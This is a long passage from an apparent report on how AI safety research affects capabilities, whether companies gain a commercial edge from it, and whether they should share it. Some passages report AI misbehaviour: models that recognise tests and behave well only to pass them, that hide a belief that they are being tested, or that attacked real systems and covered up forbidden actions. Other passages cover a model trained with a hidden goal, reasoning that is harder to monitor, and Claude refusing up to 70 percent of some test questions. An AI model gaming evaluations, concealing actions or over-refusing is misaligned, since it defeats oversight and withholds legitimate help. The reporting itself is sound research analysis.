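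Ideas also move from capability research into safety. Developers used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to make models better at mathematics and programming. Sun and colleagues borrowed this approach for their safety training, including the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1.

### Interpretability as an engineering tool

Interpretability research can make safety measures more efficient and can also help engineers design better models. The clearest past example involves induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022. These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again.

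Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to develop an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Transformers need much more computation as texts get longer. Tests based on induction heads showed that earlier alternatives were bad at recalling and comparing words, so the researchers built a new component to fix this. A small model that combined the component with parts of a transformer predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size. The component also influenced Mamba, a well-known alternative from 2023.

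Anthropic had not set out to make models more efficient on long texts, so this is a capability externality. Its size is uncertain because Fu and colleagues also drew on earlier work outside interpretability and might have found the same weakness with other tests.

More recent work uses interpretability during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified patterns of activity inside open-weight models that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. When training data encouraged one of these traits, they added the corresponding pattern during training. Because the pattern already supplied the trait, training changed the model's weights less to produce it, and the model behaved better once the researchers removed the pattern. The method caused little or no drop in scores on a test of general knowledge.

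This result and the low-compute probes in Anthropic's 2026 filters suggest that interpretability can reduce the drawbacks of safety measures. Neither made a model generally more capable. The evidence that interpretability gives a company a large capability advantage is much weaker than the evidence that human feedback does.

### Did safety-minded researchers speed up the field?

The largest alleged externality comes from work on scaling. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as they grow. They measured a model's loss, which is lower when it predicts text better. When data and training time aren't the limit, the loss depends on the number of parameters, *N*, roughly like this:

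loss ∝ N^−0.076

Making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by about 16 percent (a factor of 10^−0.076). The improvement is slow, but it continued over a huge range of sizes, so a company could estimate the gain from a much larger model before paying to train it.

Several of the researchers who wrote the paper cared a great deal about safety, and some of them, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, later founded Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay on safety that the same team had led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of these results. Critics argue that the team showed the industry what to do next and helped start the race that Anthropic now warns about.

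The main defense of OpenAI's work on scaling laws is that others would soon have done the same. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017, and Google had invented the transformer and had plenty of chips. OpenAI's advice also contained an expensive mistake. In 2022, Google's DeepMind showed that it led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little text. Defenders can add that scaling laws help people prepare for future models by making it easier to forecast what they will be like.

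There is a similar argument about training with human feedback. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, argued in 2023 that holding it back would have slowed progress only temporarily, because people would have underestimated what AI could do and then caught up more abruptly when they realized their mistake. Critics answered that human feedback made ChatGPT usable, and that ChatGPT's success brought heavy investment into AI.

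These papers probably sped up the field, because OpenAI acted on the scaling results almost immediately and its rivals followed, though we can't test this. The size of the effect depends on how long others would have taken to train a model like GPT-3. If Google would have done so a year later, the safety-minded team brought GPT-3 forward by a year at most. The effect on today's models could be smaller, since a chip shortage might have slowed later progress anyway, or larger, because of the investment that followed.

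### Which safety tests mostly measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety and capability are linked in existing language models. It compared dozens of models, using 26 chat models for its main results. The paper gave each model a single capability score based on 12 tests of general abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' test results.

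They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure, called Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

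Here are some of the results for the chat models, arranged so that a higher test score always means a safer model:

| Safety property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing what is morally wrong | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
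| Knowing how likely it is to be right | Calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

For comparison, the general capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to distinguish from them. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety tests they examined. A company could train a larger model, report higher scores on these tests and call this progress on safety.

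Bias, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks were less related to capability. As models became more capable, they flattered users more and had more dangerous knowledge, so a company can't expect to fix these problems by training a bigger model. The researchers recommend focusing safety work on problems that will remain or grow as models improve.

That is sensible as a general rule, but it can be taken too far. A problem that will disappear from models in two years can still hurt people who use today's models.

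How closely a calibration test tracks accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers score it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, adds the calibration error to a second term that is smaller when the model is more accurate. If one model is always 70 percent sure and right 70 percent of the time, and another is always 95 percent sure and right 95 percent of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their second terms are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the more accurate model gets a better (lower) Brier score. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the calibration error alone.

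Ren and colleagues are especially critical of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. They found that its usual tests measured general ability, and complained that the term had come to describe step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores. The later history of step-by-step rewards partly supports this criticism, but the problem of supervising such models could still be important.

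Correlations from a few dozen models can also be misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on several safety benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

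They also found that models with similar general knowledge could differ a lot in safety depending on which company had made them. More capable models were better at completing ordinary tasks, but they were not consistently better or worse at resisting jailbreaks, or at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This fits Ren and colleagues' broader finding that some kinds of safety don't improve automatically with capability. It also suggests that a company's choices matter, though the study can't show which ones.

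### How to test a single research project

A correlation between safety scores and capability across models can't show what effect a particular research project had. The models differ in size, data, training and developer, and all of these affect their rankings. A project can improve safety without making a model more capable, even if scores on its safety test usually correlate with capability.

InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it was built from. Scores on this benchmark rise with capability across models, so a higher score usually looks like weak evidence of progress on safety. But this gain came from InstructGPT's extra training, not from a bigger model.

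In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise researchers to ask how their work changes the balance between safety and general capabilities, which requires measuring both. They warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. A project that improves safety a little and capabilities a lot may increase overall risk.

One way to apply this advice is to train copies of the same model differently. In an invented example, a model scores 70 on capability and 50 on safety. One copy is trained with a new safety method and scores 72 and 65. A second copy gets ordinary training with the same amount of compute and scores 78 and 52. The safety method made the model slightly more capable, so its tax is negative, but the company gave up six points of capability by not spending the compute on ordinary training. Both comparisons are useful, and a company that reports only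 the first leaves out that loss.

The researchers should also report how many harmless requests the model refuses and how much each answer costs to generate, since a method can do well on reasoning tests while increasing refusals or making answers more expensive. Repeating the training several times would show whether a difference of half a point is real. Testing the method on a model close to the frontier would also help, because results from a model with 7 billion parameters may not carry over.

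Even a careful experiment of this kind measures only effects on the model being tested, and not how other people will use the idea. When Anthropic described induction heads, no test on its own models could have shown that other researchers would use the finding to design an alternative to the transformer. To estimate such effects, someone has to follow a finding for years, see who used it, and judge how soon they would have made the same progress without it.

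## Is fundamental safety research worth funding for the capability edge it may bring?

The technical advantage that fundamental safety research may bring is a good extra reason to fund it, but by itself justifies only some projects, mostly cheap ones. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn ChatGPT into a product people would pay for. Because of cases like this, some people go further and think a company should fund such research for the possible advantage even if it cares little about safety.

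### The argument in steps

The argument runs like this:

1. Even the companies that train frontier models understand little about how they work.
2. Research that improves this understanding sometimes leads to better training methods or more reliable products.
3. Most companies neglect such research, so one that invests in it can get ahead.
4. A company that wants to make money should therefore fund it, whatever it thinks about safety.

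Most researchers would agree that AI models are poorly understood. Work on human feedback and induction heads shows that safety research sometimes leads to useful techniques. But people remember the successes, and nobody has counted the projects that didn't lead to any.

Rivals that neglect fundamental safety research may have overlooked an opportunity, or they may have considered the research and decided that it wouldn't pay, which would be a warning to other companies.

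The conclusion also leaves out the alternatives. Fundamental safety research has to be more profitable than the other work the same chips and people could do, which is often capability research.

### AE Studio's negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, hopes researchers will find safety methods that make models much more capable (a large "negative alignment tax"). Every serious developer, including those with no interest in safety, would have to adopt such a method to keep up. AE Studio's main example is human feedback, which AI companies adopted largely because they couldn't compete without it.

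A safety measure that makes a model worse helps only if the developer accepts the loss, and the least careful developers are the least likely to accept it. A safety method that also improved capability would avoid this common problem.

Human feedback is a less clear example than it looks, though, because developers can use it to reward a model both for being helpful and for refusing dangerous requests. Rewarding helpfulness makes the model more useful, while rewarding refusals may make it slightly less useful. A company that cared only about sales could keep the helpfulness training and drop most of the refusal training.

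AE Studio would prefer methods in which the same property makes the model both safe and capable, so the two can't be separated like this. For instance, it suggests building AI that takes other people's goals into account whenever it makes a decision. The idea is speculative so far, but it might make the AI better at cooperating and less willing to hurt anyone.

Even if safety research made most models better, the easiest way to build a very powerful AI could still produce a dangerous one. Methods that improve today's chatbots might not be enough to make it safe.

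AE Studio has also urged the US government to fund neglected alignment research, comparing this with solar power, which fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents after decades of research and public support. Because cheap solar power became available to everyone, the comparison supports public funding of research whose benefits spread widely. It is little evidence of whether one company would gain an edge by paying for such research.

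In 2024 AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, partly to find out how they saw the relationship between safety and capability. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people. AE Studio recruited almost all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible response.

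Respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. They also generally disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are "mutually exclusive goals", but wrongly expected the community to see the two as incompatible.

Both statements are extreme, so these answers support only limited conclusions. Someone can reject a ban on research with any chance of advancing capabilities and still worry about research that probably will. Neither statement is about whether alignment research gives a company an edge. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development, so they did not simply welcome faster progress.

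Berg and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers answered this way because they see capability research moving so fast that their own work is unlikely to speed it up much. If so, the survey is weak evidence against funding safety research for a capability edge, because research that adds little to capabilities gives a company little advantage.

### Amodei on selling explanations

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more concrete commercial case, pointing out that some customers can't use AI because nobody can explain its decisions. The law may require a mortgage lender, for example, to give a reason for each decision. Other firms avoid AI in high-stakes finance or safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do a lot of damage, because nobody can put firm limits on its errors. Similarly, AI can predict patterns in DNA and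 proteins without helping biologists understand them.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. He said competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

This would be a different sort of edge from a higher score on a mathematics test. The model might be no more capable than before, but Anthropic could sell it to a bank that previously couldn't use it. The bank would need an accurate explanation of the particular decision, though, not just a plausible one.

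If Google and OpenAI had followed Amodei's advice, the field would have had more interpretability research, but Anthropic would have had less of the edge he describes. So he seems to have wanted the research at least partly for its own sake, and to have mentioned the edge to get his rivals' attention.

Most of his essay is about safety. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. He wanted something like a medical scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, and would bet on having one within five to ten years. In the meantime, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

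Amodei also noted that many parts of interpretability research don't need huge amounts of computing power. This supports the case for funding more than his point about mortgages does, because a cheap project can be worthwhile with a much smaller edge.

### Nanda on safety work that improves the product

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how the calculations inside a model produce its behavior. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he defended the view that safety work is probably bad if it doesn't improve capabilities at all. He said the goal of safety is to have models that do what people want, which is very useful commercially. A model that makes things up or finds a way to score well without doing the task is both a safety problem and a worse product.

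He made an exception for work such as testing, which helps in a different way. He also didn't think researchers should do whatever improves a model. He cared whether a project advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. He said a project that advances both a lot might be excellent.

Nanda's experience at Google also helps explain how rivals could neglect profitable research. He came to think that companies "are not efficient markets internally", and that he had therefore been badly wrong to assume someone was probably already doing any project that would make the company money. Financial markets have many people whose whole job is to find and exploit missed opportunities, but a company usually has nobody in that role for safety, and its staff are busy with existing problems.

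Like his colleague Rohin Shah, Nanda has found that a useful technique can still fail to reach a product, partly because it can be hard to implement. He imagined, for example, finding the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and turning it up. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change a complex program that many other teams rely on, and those teams might object.

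Nanda advises safety researchers to find common ground with what colleagues already want. A team that wants a tool for its own reasons will help get it adopted, and safety researchers can add to it later. So he sees commercial usefulness largely as a way to get safety methods used. He doesn't claim that this research would be the most profitable thing for a company indifferent to safety to fund.

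### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company is considering a fundamental safety project that costs $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of producing a technique worth $300 million. The expected payoff is 0.05 × $300 million = $15 million, so the company would expect to come out $5 million ahead even if it placed no value on safety.

But rivals may copy the technique. If the company keeps only a third of its value, the expected gain falls to 5, half the cost. The company should then fund the project only if it thinks the safety benefit is worth at least another 5.

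In general, the project's expected value to the company is

p × V × k + S

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the technique would be worth if nobody copied it, *k* is the share of that value the company keeps, and *S* is what the expected safety benefit is worth to the company.

This total has to exceed the cost and beat the alternatives. Suppose a capability project that costs the same has an expected return of 20. The safety project's edge is worth at most 15, even if the company keeps the technique entirely to itself, so the edge alone would not justify choosing the safety project.

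| | Company keeps all the value | Company keeps a third |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the technique | 15 | 5 |
| Safety benefit needed to cover the cost of 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Safety benefit needed to match the capability project | 5 | 15 |

A supporter of the argument could reply that 20 is too high a return to assume for the next capability project. Companies presumably fund their best capability projects first, so the next one may be worth less than the average. If Anthropic's 6 percent share for safety is roughly typical, companies have already tried far more ideas in capability research than in safety research. If the next capability project returned only 12, the safety project would have the higher return as long as its results stayed secret.

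The argument is strongest when the safety project is cheap. Suppose the same project cost 2 instead of 10. Capability research that turns 10 into 20 would turn 2 into 4, while the safety project would have an expected gain of 5 even if rivals copied it, and 15 if they didn't. A project with a few researchers studying small models could plausibly be cheap enough, while one that needs thousands of chips for months probably wouldn't be.

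To match a return of 20 from the capability edge alone, the original project would need a 6.7 percent chance of success if the company kept all the value, or 20 percent if it kept a third. In practice, nobody can read a proposal to study how models represent deception and tell whether its chance of success is 5 percent or 7 percent, so managers can justify or reject almost any project this way, depending on how optimistic they are.

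The payoff is also very uneven. A company that funded 20 such projects would get one success on average, but would have a 36 percent chance of getting none (0.95^20). It would spend 200 and probably wait years to learn the results. That's hard to defend to managers who plan six months ahead, as OpenAI's president told his staff to do.

Even a company that cares little about safety may value the safety benefit of this research for commercial reasons. Research that helped prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, or find its cause faster, could save a lot of money without making any model more capable. These savings are probably a stronger commercial reason to fund safety research than the chance of a new technique, though they favor applied work more than fundamental work.

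### An edge is worth more when it stays secret

In the worked example, keeping the technique secret raised its expected gain from 5 to 15. Secrecy often reduces safety benefits, though, because a method that makes models less dangerous does more good when every developer uses it.

Suppose the expected safety benefit is worth 3 if only one company uses the technique and 9 if all of them do. Keeping it secret gives a total of 15 + 3 = 18, and sharing it gives 5 + 9 = 14. Even a company that counted the full safety benefit to everyone would therefore do better to keep the technique secret. It would share only if it valued the wider safety benefit at more than 13. A company that funded the project purely for the capability edge would hardly count the benefit to other people.

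The more a company justifies safety research by the capability edge it may bring, the more reason it has to withhold the results from the people who could use them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. It uses two copies of the model. One takes a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the recovered numbers close to the real ones. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions that people can understand, but the researchers found that the descriptions were readable and became more informative as training went on.

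Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In May 2026 the company released the code for training the tool, along with versions for popular open models. This gave up part of a possible edge, a year after Amodei had written about a unique advantage. Rivals would still have to train versions for their own models and learn to use them well, so Anthropic probably kept some of its lead.

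### Objections and replies

A company that funds safety research to gain a capability edge will probably judge the research by how much it improves capabilities. Suppose a team studying deception accidentally finds a way to train models faster. The next year, its manager doubles the work on faster training and lets the work on deception lapse, though the team still has "safety" in its name and may even have a larger budget.

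Nanda's advice about common ground is a partial answer. If Gemini already ran a program that checked the model's internal activity for signs of cyberattacks, engineers could add a check for deception with much less effort than building one from scratch. Commercial interest in one tool would then make the next safety measure easier to build. But this helps only when researchers already know what to check for. It does little for fundamental research that nobody can yet turn into a tool, and a manager interested in the capability edge would drop that research first.

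Another objection is that a special budget for safety research adds nothing, because if the research improves the product, the company will do it anyway when it needs to. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that companies don't really work this way. They do try to fix a problem once it appears, but by then they are in a hurry and choose a proven method, usually training the model on more examples of good behavior. He thinks this often works but would fail for deception, and he wants other tools to be ready before a company needs them.

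This is a good reply for problems that companies don't yet have, but a weaker one for ordinary problems that already annoy customers, such as models making things up. Funding adds the most when it goes to highly theoretical research, because companies are least likely to do that work without special funding. But theoretical results tend to apply to many kinds of models and can help any developer who reads them, so they are a poor source of advantage for one company.

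Safety research could also lead companies to release dangerous models sooner. Suppose a company won't release a model that misbehaves in more than 1 percent of its tests. Its new model misbehaves in 4 percent, and it also has a serious flaw that the tests don't detect. A new safety method cuts the test failures to half a percent but doesn't fix the hidden flaw. The company then releases the model, which it would have held back without the method.

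How much this matters depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If competition would have pushed it to release the model anyway, cutting the visible failures was a clear improvement. It also depends on the kind of research, because some fundamental work exposes hidden flaws. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When interpretability researchers found the internal pattern associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

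That research made the model look worse before release, so it's hard to argue that the work sped up a careless launch. The objection is much stronger against methods that improve a model's behavior on known tests without showing why the model behaves that way.

A capability edge can also make a race between companies more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player ahead faster, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The researchers tested whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude toward risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development.

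If companies behave like the players in the game, a safety technique that gives one of them an edge could lead the others to take more risks. People playing a game are only a rough guide to how executives behave. But the game may understate the problem in one respect, because each player's risky choices threatened only that player. An accident with a powerful AI could also hurt people outside the company, so the company has less reason to avoid risks.

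The usual reply is that a careful company can use its lead to slow down. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He thinks restricting chip exports to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability to work. For a company, the argument depends on whether it would use its lead for safety rather than to win more customers.

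Supporters can also say that most safety research produces a capability edge too small to affect the race. That's probably true, but it weakens their own argument, because an edge that small gives a company little reason to pay for the research.

### Have companies kept paying for basic interpretability?

Interpretability is a good test of the argument because people expected it to improve both safety and products. For years, its most ambitious goal was to understand a model completely, by identifying the parts of its internal activity and how they interact. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from this as their main goal.

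Google DeepMind's team made its change gradually over a year and announced it in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues wrote that a near-complete account of a model still felt far out of reach, and that they would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure their progress on practical tasks. Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where an incomplete understanding of the model had been enough to help.

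Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million such concepts in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the researchers had probably found at most about 3 percent of them.

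Google DeepMind's researchers had improved their autoencoders' technical scores but couldn't tell what those scores meant for understanding a model. They learned more quickly when they tried practical tasks, though much of what they found was discouraging. They had predicted that autoencoders would help detect kinds of harmful requests that the detector hadn't been trained on, and this was largely false.

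Sparse autoencoders did prove to have some use. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic researchers once trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. But for monitoring a model in use, he now favors probes, which take little compute and are much older than mechanistic interpretability. The attempt to understand models completely has therefore contributed little to some of the most useful tools.

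Nanda still wants companies to invest in the field. He said he once thought it had a low chance of mattering enormously, but had come to think it had a high chance of mattering a fair amount.

Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried people.

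The comparison with Newton may be a good reason for society to fund basic research, but a company would find it hard to act on. If nobody can predict what a discovery will be useful for, the company can't know that it will bring an edge.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully, but over the past year had moved toward research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while putting its internal activity into words was proving more practical.

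The work had also become more urgent because researchers feared that a model's written reasoning would become less useful for catching bad behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needed to investigate why its models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depended on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

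Tools that put a model's internal activity into words are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. So Anthropic is still some way from Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. The change of direction may well help Anthropic reach it, because finding a model's problems doesn't require fully explaining how the model works.

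Both teams said they changed course for safety reasons and because full understanding had turned out to be so hard, not to make more money. Anthropic's team also kept some basic research, including work on how training in one situation affects a model's behavior in others. The changes therefore weren't simply a drift of safety funding into product work.

Google and Anthropic both moved away from the most fundamental part of the research, seeking a complete understanding of models, and toward work with results they could see sooner. This is evidence against relying on a possible capability edge to fund long-term basic research. If a complete understanding had looked likely to bring a large commercial advantage, both companies would have had a strong reason to keep pursuing it, and they were better placed than almost anyone to judge. They changed direction even though the chief executive of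 one had publicly said he wanted such an edge.

Researchers may also have given up too early on understanding how models work inside. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they misread some of the early evidence that models are hopelessly tangled. Almost no unit in the last layer of one well-known image model seemed to have a clear meaning, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the model's design and weak research tools. He reports that in a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. He now thinks researchers can understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

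He calls this a working hypothesis. Understanding most of a model's units is also far from understanding the whole model. The design improvements he describes were meant to help models learn better, so in this case capability research seems to have accidentally made models easier to understand.

Cammarata, formerly at OpenAI, now works at Goodfire, a startup backed by Anthropic that studies why AI models behave as they do. His research particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026).

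That price suggests a major AI company can see great commercial value in understanding its models. But Altman and other OpenAI leaders held several of their conversations with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were rushing to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A company that waits for an emergency before investing in safety research may still be able to buy what it needs, but only if someone else has already funded the work.

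## Should a company share its safety research with rivals?

A company should usually publish a method that makes models less dangerous, since keeping it secret protects only the company's own customers. The exceptions are findings that would mainly help rivals build stronger models, or help attackers get past existing safeguards. It can be hard to recognize those findings in advance, and the people judging them work for a company that may profit from secrecy.

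### What a safety paper can give away

Suppose a company finds a way to stop its model from claiming to have finished work it never did. The company might be able to explain the method in a paragraph, and a rival's engineers could probably get it working from that. But other researchers can't check the result without knowing how large the model was, what data it was trained on and when in training the company applied the method. Rivals with no interest in honest models could use the same details to improve their own training.

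A safety method may also make models more capable, as training on human feedback did. Publishing such a method gives up a competitive advantage and speeds up the whole field.

Sometimes attackers are a bigger worry than rivals. When Anthropic described the tricks that had beaten its earlier misuse filters, it already had better filters to publish alongside them. A company that finds a flaw it can't yet fix has a much better reason to delay publication.

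Sharing safety research also benefits the company that does it. A serious accident at one company can bring political pressure on all of them, so each has some interest in its rivals' safety. Outsiders may find mistakes that the company's own staff missed. And many researchers want to publish, so a company that forbids it may struggle to hire them.

### Between publishing everything and staying silent

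| Option | What rivals learn | Who can check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the paper, code and data | Everything, at once | Anyone |
| Publish after a delay | Everything, later | Anyone, later |
| Publish part of it | The idea or a tool, without the training details | Anyone, but only in part |
| Tell selected companies | Details, for the chosen few | Those companies |
| Give outside researchers access | Only what the researchers may publish | Those researchers |
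| Stay silent | Nothing, unless staff leave or talk | Nobody outside |

Publishing after a delay is a sensible compromise only if something useful happens in the meantime. Suppose secrecy is worth $2 million a month to the company, while users of other models lose safety worth $3 million a month (both figures are invented). A six-month delay would gain the company $12 million and cost everyone else $18 million, so a company that counts both would publish immediately. If the figures were reversed, it would wait until rivals found the method themselves. A fixed delay is easier to justify when the first months differ from the later ones, for instance because engineers need 90 days to repair a flaw before attackers hear about it.

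Partial release works well when a tool is useful without the company's secrets. For example, Anthropic has a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words, and outsiders can use and test the method on open models without access to Claude's internals.

Companies can also share directly with each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways, including reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, and pooling chips for safety work. Pooled chips could help smaller developers and keep safety research going when a company is short of compute. Private sharing keeps dangerous details away from attackers, but it also leaves out universities and uninvited developers, and the public can't judge whether the companies share anything important.

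A company can keep its methods secret and still let outside researchers check its claims. Readers may then have to trust the researchers' conclusions without seeing all the evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November 2026 report.

### The debate over interpretability

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about whether to publish, because knowing how a model works could help people make it safer or more capable.

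The best argument for publishing safety research is that it rarely improves capabilities by accident. Many engineers are trying to make models more capable, and most of their ideas fail, so researchers who only want to understand a model seem unlikely to stumble on a large improvement that those engineers missed. The safety benefit also depends heavily on publication, since researchers build on each other's tools and correct each other's errors. Keeping most interpretability papers secret would certainly slow safety research and might barely affect capabilities.

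People who favor caution reply that a company trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would want interpretability research and try to hire the people who do it. Their best evidence is a case like the discovery of induction heads, which other researchers soon used to design an alternative to the transformer. Authors can't foresee every use of a paper or take it back once it's published.

Both sides have drawn comparisons with nuclear physics. In 1940, physicists in the United States kept secret their finding that very pure graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy was worthwhile because the American group knew which result mattered and why. It would have made much less sense to keep all physics secret in case some of it one day helped somebody build a bomb.

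The same rule seems right for interpretability. Researchers should publish by default and hold back a paper when they can name the capability gain they expect from it.

But the rule works less well inside a frontier company. Unlike a university group, a frontier company can withhold a finding and still use it in its own models, so secrecy slows down only its rivals. Outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld the paper for safety or for profit, and the staff who made the decision may not be sure either. Even without pressure from a manager, researchers like to do work that excites their colleagues, and at an AI company many of those colleagues are most excited by better models.

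### What the companies do

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues that a paper should be published. Some of the scientists said the company was also reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its competitors.

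These rules were reportedly meant to protect Google's commercial position and weren't aimed at safety research in particular. They could still affect it, because a paper showing that Gemini is less safe than a rival model would be embarrassing as well as useful. But DeepMind still published unflattering research. That December, its interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on some practical tasks.

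In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each company turned off some safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions on some tests of whether a model makes things up, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

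Felstead argues that testing by rivals helps companies find problems they would overlook in their own models. These tests also give away few secrets, because the testers see how a model behaves without learning how the developer trained it. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, since the developer could still fix them before launch, but it would also show a competitor what the developer was about to release.

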